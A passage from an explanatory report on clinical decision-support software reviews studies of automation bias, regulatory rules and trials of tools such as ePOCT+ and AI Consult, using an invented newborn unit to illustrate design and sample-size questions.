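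Some information made doctors look more closely at the patient. One display flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, although her latest scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw this searched for more evidence about her heart and decided she could tolerate more fluid. A list of the features that made a patient typical of similar cases had no visible effect on anyone. Many AI explanations contain similar lists.

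Evidence shown without a recommendation still influences doctors, because the choice of what to list changes what they consider. In four cases, doctors dropped a plan after seeing that few colleagues had chosen it. This is helpful if the colleagues were right, but spreads a bad habit if they weren't. The study can't show which happened, because these cases had no agreed right answer. The counts are also rough, since only five or six doctors saw each combination of display and patient.

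For the newborn unit, the most promising item to show is probably whatever is unusual for the particular baby. A message such as "Pulse 30 above her average yesterday, temperature normal" gives a temporary nurse the comparison that the expert nurse makes from memory.

### Before or after the clinician commits

*Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements, in which the software gives its advice with the case, after the clinician has made a judgment, or only when the clinician asks for it. The second seems safest because the advice can't influence the clinician's first impression.

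*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two arrangements on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, using PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. In the serial arrangement, doctors made a diagnosis, read PULSE's suggestions and then answered again. In the concurrent arrangement, they had the suggestions from the start. PULSE alone ranked the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases. Without help, junior specialists did so in 35% and residents, who are less experienced, in 23%.

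| Arrangement | Doctors | Correct first choice, with PULSE | Correlation with PULSE's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serial | Five junior specialists | 48% to 56% | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Concurrent | Three junior specialists | 45% to 60% | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Concurrent | Three residents | 49% to 62% | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Accuracy was similar in both arrangements, but, perhaps surprisingly, the doctors who committed to an answer first ended up closer to PULSE. Perhaps doctors who have finished their own search treat the advice as a correction, while those who have it from the start treat it as one more source of ideas. The difference could also be chance, since the two arrangements involved different people, the residents all worked concurrently, and a few stubborn individuals among the 11 doctors could account for all of it.

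Doctors in the serial group corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong first answers after reading PULSE's output. They also sometimes gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion, but all five doctors made more corrections than new errors.

An older experiment shows how large that second effect can be. In the 2021 pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions, saw fictitious AI advice and then judged them again. On everyday cases, correct advice raised their accuracy from 74% to 87%. Wrong advice cut the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and left the doctors slightly more confident, even though they had already committed to their own judgments.

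Asking clinicians for their judgment before showing them the advice leaves a record of their unaided opinion, which a hospital can use to measure whether the advice helps. If a nurse is already looking at the baby, the newborn tool could hold back its estimate until the nurse taps "worried" or "not worried". Otherwise, there is no judgment to wait for, and the tool has to show its estimate without waiting.

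### Who selects the details

When a nurse chooses what to enter, the tool's advice depends on what the nurse thinks is relevant. A nurse who believes that a baby is just cold may enter the pallor and the cold feet but leave out that the baby didn't fuss at the nappy change. The tool's advice will then tend to match the nurse's belief, and it will look like an independent second opinion.

Reading the details from the record avoids this for anything a monitor measures, but the charts on this unit don't include fussing. A sensible compromise is for the tool to collect pulse and temperature itself and prompt for colour and fussing every time, with "not checked" as an option.

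When clinicians use a language model, they usually choose the details by writing a prompt. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians do this with complex written cases. Seven used the model however they liked. They mostly wrote simple prompts to look up a fact or confirm what they already thought, then skimmed the reply for the part they wanted. The other five had to write a referral note to a specialist and use it as their prompt, and they engaged more deeply with the model's reasoning.

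The effect is plausible because writing a referral makes a clinician set out the whole case and state the question. But the two groups were small and contained different people, and the researchers didn't measure whether the notes led to better decisions. The clinicians also disliked probabilistic language and nested screens. The newborn tool might do better with "about 3 in 10 babies like this have an infection" than with a percentage and a link to the details.

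### Grading the alerts

Nurses will soon ignore alerts that interrupt them for every slight risk. Many tools therefore grade their alerts by severity. AI Consult, which checks clinicians' decisions at clinics in Kenya, uses green, yellow and red.

On the invented newborn unit, 479 of the 2,000 babies assessed in a year are above the 10% threshold. If the tool sounded an alert only for the 106 with both signs (30 of them infected), staff would hear about two a week. For the other 373 babies, the tool would show a silent message on the screen, about one a day.

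The silent messages would cover 50 infected babies, more than the audible ones would. Each baby with a silent message is less likely to be infected, but there are many more of these babies. Staff therefore shouldn't ignore a message because it has a lower grade. The tool could give the message a deadline, such as "check again within 30 minutes", and sound an alert if nobody does.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes

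There is mixed evidence that clinicians who can see the reasons for advice accept it when the reasons are good, and only weak evidence that they reject it when the reasons are bad, although designers often hope for both.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so an explanation that merely made people more willing to agree would also have raised accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the image areas behind the prediction raised it to 88.5%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

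*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) is the best-known test of how wrong AI advice affects clinicians. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Predictions from a normal model, with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not make up for the harm.

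Automation bias is following a machine's advice when one's own evidence shows it to be wrong. Training in the use of AI doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 22 doctors received error-free recommendations from a language model and 22 received some flawed ones. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The gap was wider for the top diagnosis alone, at 90.5% against 76.1%. Because both groups had advice, the trial doesn't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

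An explanation probably helps with errors only if the clinician can check it against something else. A nurse can't check "The model gave weight to heart rate", but can check "Pulse 185 at 02:10" because the nurse may remember that the baby was screaming then, which could explain the high pulse.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the advice

Clinicians might still learn to distrust a bad tool by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online.

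Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to recovery. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

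| | Experiment 1 (drug works) | Experiment 2 (drug is useless) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effect, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effect, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. Their attitudes to AI, measured in the first experiment, made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

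This happened partly because following the labels changed what the physicians saw. In the first experiment, an average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" ones. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would get better and 14 in the second. A physician who noticed only how many in each group recovered would conclude that the labels were right. To see the mistake, the physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other, who recovered at the same rate.

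The newborn tool could mislead staff in the same way if they test mainly the babies it flags.

These experiments don't show how a doctor would treat a familiar disease. The physicians had only the label and the recoveries to judge by, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so trusting it at first was reasonable. Vinas and colleagues accept that some of the behaviour may reflect sensible deference to a system rather than bias. Their participants' professions were also self-reported. Because every physician saw AI labels, the experiments can't show whether labels from a human colleague would have misled them just as much. But deference doesn't explain the ratings well, because the physicians rated the drug after seeing all 60 results, which gave them enough evidence to correct their judgment.

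### The US rule on reviewable advice

US law relies on clinicians' ability to review advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some decision-support software from that category since 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. FDA issued one version on January 6, 2026 and replaced it on January 29.

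One condition in the law, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software lets health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. In practice, according to an analysis in the National Law Review, the developer should describe in plain language the tool's intended users, inputs, methods, data sources, test results and weaknesses. The tool should also show the patient facts behind each recommendation.

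Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the law hasn't changed, but the FDA's new guidance is more lenient. Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that says "Call the doctor about an infection test" might therefore qualify.

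Urgent decisions remain a problem. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA used to treat software for time-critical decisions as failing the condition on what kind of recommendation a tool may give. It now considers urgency under the condition about review, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to examine the basis of the advice. Another article in the National Law Review notes that the agency also looks at how automated the software is. Covington expects little practical change and adds that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". Deciding how to treat a newborn with a suspected infection could easily count, and the hospital's tool might then need regulation as a device no matter how readable its rules are.

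The FDA's concern about urgency is reasonable, but the experiments suggest a more basic weakness in its rule. The rule depends on whether clinicians can review the basis for advice, but they may not review it even when they can. The physicians in the drug experiments saw every result they needed and were under no reported time pressure.

Clinicians may also go along with advice they doubt for legal reasons. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A hospital can't change that, but it can make rejecting advice as quick as accepting it. The newborn tool could offer a "disagree" button with a few common reasons, such as "baby was crying". If nurses keep choosing the same reason, the rules should include it as an exception.

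### Losing the skill

Rejecting bad advice takes skill, and relying on the tool may weaken that skill. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres started using such a system and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

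The doctors may have come to depend on the marks, but this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so it doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, and the centres were doing more colonoscopies by then, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study doesn't show what happens to beginners, and three months is too short to show whether the drop would last. The results are still a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere.

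Colonoscopy also relies more on spotting abnormalities than on reasoning, so it is more relevant to the newborn nurse, whose main skill is noticing that a baby has changed.

Software could also build doctors' skills. QMR could generate practice patients in the 1980s. Huang and colleagues suggest using systems like PULSE to give trainees many simulated rare cases with immediate feedback, but they didn't test whether doctors became better at working alone.

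If skill does fade, the next team of knowledge engineers will have less to capture. If the hospital interviews its nurses again in five years, they may name pallor and a fast pulse because the tool has prompted them for both on every shift, and forget a sign it never mentions. A judgment analysis of decisions they made with the tool would partly recover the tool's weights. Several nurses might agree closely because they had all learned from the same software, so their agreement would be less reassuring than usual. The second version of the tool could then repeat a mistake from the first, with experts appearing to confirm it.

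The hospital should therefore keep the recordings and transcripts of the original interviews, along with the rules the team drew from them. It could recruit some of its future experts from units that don't use the tool, and regularly give its own nurses cases to judge without the tool. It could also track whether nurses enter "worried" or "not worried" before they see the tool's estimate. If nurses begin to miss more infections in these unaided judgments, the hospital will know that they are losing the skill while some of them can still teach it.

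## What trials of clinicians working with these tools have found

The hospital has tested its newborn tool and designed the screen, but it still doesn't know whether night nurses do better with the tool. The answer depends on what the hospital measures. Accuracy on cases is how often clinicians reach the right answer about patients described in writing. Quality of care is whether they do the right things for real patients, such as testing a pale baby promptly. Patient outcomes are results such as how many babies become seriously ill.

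A tool can improve one of these without improving the others. A nurse who correctly diagnoses a baby in a written case with the tool may be too busy to open it on the ward, and a baby who is tested an hour sooner may not recover any faster.

### GPT-4 and written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial. Fifty physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine worked through written cases. All of them could use their ordinary resources, such as medical reference sites, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The scoring gave credit for plausible diagnoses, for the findings for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. The two groups' scores differed by about two percentage points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians who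 didn't have it.

Physicians got almost no benefit from access to GPT-4, even though the model alone diagnosed better than they did. One possible reason is how they used it. The researchers wrote a careful prompt to test GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own prompts. Some physicians may have used the model only to look up facts, and others may have dismissed good advice.

The same group's next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about patient care, such as which test to order or whether a treatment is worth its risks. It randomised 92 physicians to answer questions about five cases with or without GPT-4. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 67 of them were attending physicians, who have finished their training, and the cases came from real patient encounters. This time the physicians with GPT-4 scored about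 6.5 percentage points higher. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from thinking for longer.

In a trial with 70 clinicians, the software made its own diagnosis and then wrote a commentary on where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were 85% accurate when they saw the software's opinion first and 82% accurate when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. The commentary may have helped by pointing out disagreements that a busy clinician could miss.

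GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these trials are a poor guide to how accurate a current model would be. They are still evidence that a model's score when working alone does not predict the score of a physician who uses it.

### Faster but no more accurate

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool that European regulators have cleared for medical use. Johannes Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. The physicians diagnosed three published cases unaided, then diagnosed them again using either the tool or their usual resources.

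| | Prof. Valmed | Ordinary resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct first choice, unaided | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first choice, with help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three choices, with help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Accuracy rose by half among physicians who used the tool, but it rose just as much among those who looked things up without it. Without this second group, the trial would have made the tool seem responsible for the gain. When physicians could name three diagnoses, those with the tool did better, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance, so the tool's only clear advantage was speed.

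On its own, the tool also got 33.3% of its first choices right. Physicians who adopted its answers would have reached the same figure, and the researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance. Physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% with the tool, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened. The two minutes saved are valuable if clinicians spend them on the patient, but clinicians who are more confident and no more accurate may stop looking too soon.

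Results from 82 physicians give a good idea of how physicians handle these three cases, but not of how they would handle others. All three diseases are rare (one was Cogan syndrome, which affects the eyes and ears), and a tool that happened to recognise one more of them would have looked far better.

### Combining answers without a conversation

Tretow and colleagues, in a meta-analysis that they updated in 2026, combined 42 studies of clinicians working with AI and found a small average benefit, g = 0.22. Researchers use Hedges' g to combine studies that score people on different scales:

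g = difference between the two groups' average scores ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and g also includes a small correction for studies with few participants. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.22 means a gain of 2.2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the better group would score higher than about 59% of the other group, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The average can include tools that helped a lot and tools that did harm, so it can't be used to predict how a particular tool will perform.

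Combining clinicians' judgments with those of AI may improve accuracy more than clinicians usually manage when using these tools. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already made on written cases with the answers of five language models. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models tended to make different mistakes. When the models missed a diagnosis, a physician had often named it.

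But no physician in that study saw a model's answer. A formula merged the physicians' and models' lists afterwards, so no physician could abandon a correct diagnosis because of a model's answer or ignore a good suggestion. A hospital could do the same by collecting a doctor's opinion and a model's separately and combining them with software. This would be practical for a difficult referral, but hardly for a nurse deciding at 3 a.m. whether to call for help.

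Microsoft tested its MAI-DxO system without clinicians using it. The system directs a language model to ask questions and order tests one step at a time. In 2025 Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians could not consult colleagues, reference books or search engines, as doctors normally would on such cases. The result is impressive evidence about the software, but the GPT-4 trials are a reason not to assume that a physician using MAI-DxO would also reach 85%.

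### ePOCT+ and antibiotics

Researchers have also tested some tools in working clinics. One easily measured aim of ePOCT+, the decision tree for sick children, was to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023) randomised 40 primary care facilities in Tanzania to use the tool or continue as usual. The trial included 44,306 consultations with children under 15.

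Staff prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of first consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% without it. To check whether prescribing fewer antibiotics had harmed the children, the researchers contacted families about a week later. They counted a clinical failure if a child was neither cured nor better, or had been unexpectedly admitted to hospital. This happened to 3.7% of children with the tool and 3.8% without it.

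A small trial could miss a real difference in safety even when the percentages are similar, so Tan and colleagues decided in advance that the data must rule out a risk of failure 1.3 or more times the usual risk. The tool met this requirement. The adjusted ratio was 0.97, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.85 to 1.10, well below 1.3. Deaths were too rare to compare reliably, with nine among children treated with the tool and 11 among the others.

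The 23.2% figure covers only the consultations that staff completed in ePOCT+, about three quarters of the total. Staff may have skipped the tool when they had already decided to give an antibiotic. When Tan and colleagues assumed that every child without a recorded treatment had received one, the reduction shrank from 46 percentage points to 34. Staff also reported their own prescriptions, and those with the tool knew that mentors were comparing clinics' antibiotic rates, which gave them a reason to under-report. The true reduction is probably closer to 34 points, which is still very large.

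### A less certain safety result in Rwanda

Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, found almost the same effect in 32 Rwandan health centres. Sixteen used ePOCT+ from the start, and the other 16 began using it five months later. The antibiotic prescribing rate was 24.5% with the tool and 70.5% without it, and the second group's rate fell to 27.5% after it adopted the tool. If every unfinished consultation is counted as an antibiotic prescription, the rates in the first comparison become 43.3% with the tool and 80.0% without it.

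The researchers chose which centres started first by considering geography and trying to balance the groups, so the centres may have differed in unmeasured ways. This makes one safety result hard to interpret. Severe outcomes, nearly all of them hospital stays that the clinic had not arranged, affected 0.66% of children in the early group and 0.36% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the risk was 1.88 times as high with the tool.

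Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that the early group's patients were sicker to begin with. They point out that severe outcomes did not rise significantly when the second group adopted the tool. But the estimated risk in that group was 1.64 times the earlier risk, with an interval from 0.94 to 2.85, so a substantial increase remains possible. They also cite the early group's higher rate of severe diagnoses, but ePOCT+ prompts staff to look for severe illness, which would itself raise that rate.

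The randomised trial in Tanzania is more reassuring: the corresponding ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.69. Overall recovery in Rwanda was also similar with and without the tool. A health ministry could reasonably adopt ePOCT+ on this evidence, but it should keep counting unexpected hospital stays.

### How much credit the algorithm deserves

Clinics with ePOCT+ received a decision tree, pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, and rapid tests for haemoglobin and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. In Tanzania, mentors also visited every two to three months and contacted staff several times a month, and staff could see how their clinic's prescribing compared with others. The comparison clinics got refresher training and basic equipment, but not the new tests or the mentoring.

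The trials therefore measured the combined effect of the tools' parts, but other studies help to separate them. ALMANACH, an earlier algorithm from Tanzania, did not use a C-reactive protein blood test. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a 2026 review, reports that 15.4% of children managed with ALMANACH received an antibiotic, compared with 84.3% under standard care. So an algorithm can greatly reduce antibiotic prescribing without that test, at least when researchers are closely involved.

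*A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (2017) describes a randomised comparison of ALMANACH with e-POCT, the predecessor of ePOCT+. e-POCT added blood tests and changed some of the rules. Antibiotic prescribing was about 11% with e-POCT and about 30% with ALMANACH. The combined changes clearly reduced prescribing, but the trial didn't test them separately, so it can't show whether the tests or the new rules mattered more.

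Results from routine health programmes have been weaker. Tan and colleagues cite studies of other algorithms in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and South Africa that found little or no reduction in antibiotic prescribing. Kulinkina and colleagues describe a study in Kenya and Senegal in which prescribing fell by 15% to 23%. It used a similar algorithm with pulse oximeters but no test for C-reactive protein, and the mentoring was different.

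The algorithm probably accounts for a good part of the effect, because it specifies when staff should test and what they should do with the result. But a country that copied only the software should expect a smaller effect. Similarly, if the first hospital also hired a specialist nurse to teach the night staff, hospitals that adopted only the newborn tool should expect a smaller effect.

### AI Consult and the quality of care

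Unlike ePOCT+, AI Consult uses a language model to read the notes as a clinician writes them, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Kenya, gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in early 2025. Most were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits.

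To measure quality, 108 physicians read notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Roughly 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 29% of visits with it, or one fewer error for every 18 visits. The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool.

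When two physicians read the notes from the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.23). Random disagreement usually hides a difference between groups instead of creating one, so it doesn't explain the improvement. A more serious problem is that clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a physician reading a fuller note may judge the care to be better even if it was the same. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where good notes and good care are hardest to tell apart. But the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines, which better note-taking alone is less likely to explain.

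Managers had to do a lot to get clinicians to act on the software's alerts. In the first month, clinicians who saw red alerts left about as many unresolved as the comparison group, for whom the software ran silently. Penda then offered coaching, appointed enthusiastic clinicians to encourage others, and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were 4% lower than in the comparison group in the first month, a difference small enough to be chance, and 13% lower afterwards. The comparison group received no such coaching, so the study can't separate its effect from the software's.

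Patients did not clearly benefit. About a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the question.

Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Patients whom a reviewer judged to have received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate medicines (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they were satisfied to leave with a prescription. A clinic that judged its success only by return visits could reward unnecessary antibiotics.

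OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powers AI Consult, paid for the study and helped analyze the data, and several of the study's authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Independent researchers made up a larger share of the team that ran the next trial.

### The randomised trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. An expert panel decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing who had used the tool.

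Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Based on these counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. But the trial's main result was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, or 23% lower odds with the tool.

The likely reason is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics. The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group than in the other. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse. Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result:

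| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Kenyan trial's adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, since one officer with many patients and many failures could distort the raw totals. Agweyu and colleagues planned this adjustment in advance, so they did not choose it to rescue a disappointing result. But they do not give failure rates for each clinic, so the uneven mix of patients is the most plausible explanation for the reversal but is unproven.

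Even the adjusted result doesn't show that the tool worked. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a slight increase. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that clinicians could ignore. The results make a benefit of that size unlikely, but a modest benefit is still possible.

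Quality of care again appeared to improve. Expert reviewers rated 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for both diagnosis and treatment plan. This result has the same weakness as the 2025 one, and clinicians could also copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. The researchers found little change in specific actions. Clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and 79% when they didn't, and new diagnoses of high blood pressure were no more common with it. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements, but the contrast is a good reason to check ratings of notes against what clinicians did.

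Running the language model cost about four US cents per patient. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, but the researchers added this analysis afterwards, and it excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

One reason for the weak effect on patients may be that clinicians often didn't follow the tool's recommendations. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied red alerts, the most serious kind.

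| The panel's rating of the advice | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 3.1% |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 1.1% |

About 92% of the advice was safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. They followed it partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged that clinicians had good reason for how they responded in only 28.4% of cases, though following advice in part can be sensible, for example when a recommended test isn't available.

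Requiring clinicians to obey every red alert would be a poor solution, because it would have put 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice into practice in this sample alone. Penda's coaching in 2025 is a more promising model, because it made clinicians pay attention to alerts but left the decision to them. In the 2026 trial, the researchers added no incentives for using the tool, which may be closer to what most hospitals would do.

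Clinicians can also like a tool without using it consistently. In Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues' *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026), staff saw an earlier version of AI Consult as a helpful aid that left them in charge. That version ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda redesigned it to run automatically.

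*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week emergency department pilot of SHAKED, a system built on several language models. One unit had the system and a parallel unit worked without it, with 1,138 patients in total (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*). Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

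Use also fell within each shift. Each additional hour at work multiplied the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 0.72, so a doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors may also spend the end of a shift finishing with patients they have already assessed. Fatigue within shifts can't by itself explain the decline over the four weeks unless shifts were getting longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients SHAKED was useful for. They were much more likely to use it when they needed a radiology consultation.

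In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), SHAKED's developers said it had cut waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes at Rambam hospital in Haifa. The pilot found that consultation times fell by about nine minutes, which could be due to chance. The two figures may measure different things over different periods, but the pilot had a parallel unit for comparison.

A drop in use over the shift would be especially harmful on the newborn unit, where the tool is mainly meant to help at night. The hospital should record use by hour of the shift, since an average of 50% could mean that use falls from 100% at 9 p.m. to zero at 5 a.m.

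### Comparing hand-built tools with language models

The fall in antibiotics with ePOCT+ looks far more impressive than AI Consult's uncertain effect on treatment failure, but one is a change in what clinicians did and the other is a change in what happened to patients. ePOCT+ did not clearly improve recovery either, and the Tanzanian trial set out to show only that recovery was no worse. The conditions were also very different:

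| | ePOCT+ in Tanzania | AI Consult in the 2026 trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the advice | A decision tree that clinicians had reviewed | A language model with written instructions |
| Patients | Children under 15 | All ages |
| What staff had to do | Answer the tool's questions in order | Write notes as usual and read the alerts |
| Problem it addressed | Mainly unnecessary antibiotics | Errors of any kind |
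| Extra support | New tests, mentoring and comparisons between clinics | No added incentives |
| Comparison group | Usual care, mostly in small public facilities | Usual care in a private network with regular audits |

Antibiotic use was in one respect easy to reduce, because staff in the comparison clinics gave antibiotics to 70% of children and most didn't need them. Clinicians using AI Consult had no single habit that common for the software to correct, and no new blood test to reassure them that a child with a fever could safely go home without antibiotics.

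Korom and colleagues report that in 2019 and 2020 Penda added hand-built decision trees for some common conditions to its records. Together with other efforts to improve quality, the trees raised the share of care that followed guidelines from 40%, the national level, to over 90% within a year. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much the trees contributed. Still, AI Consult had to improve on clinics that had already made the easier gains. Penda turned to a language model because the trees covered only a few of the problems its clinicians saw each day.

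Decision trees and language models may therefore work best together. A tree suits a common decision with an agreed answer, and a language model can comment on the many cases that no tree covers. To find out which is better for the same decision, researchers would have to compare them in similar clinics with the same tests, training and mentoring.

### What one newborn unit could measure

Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The newborn unit has a similar problem. It assesses 2,000 babies a year, of whom 100 are infected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of those 100 now become seriously ill, which is 0.5% of all the babies assessed, and that the tool would halve this to 0.25%. The usual formula for the number of babies needed in each group is:

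n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

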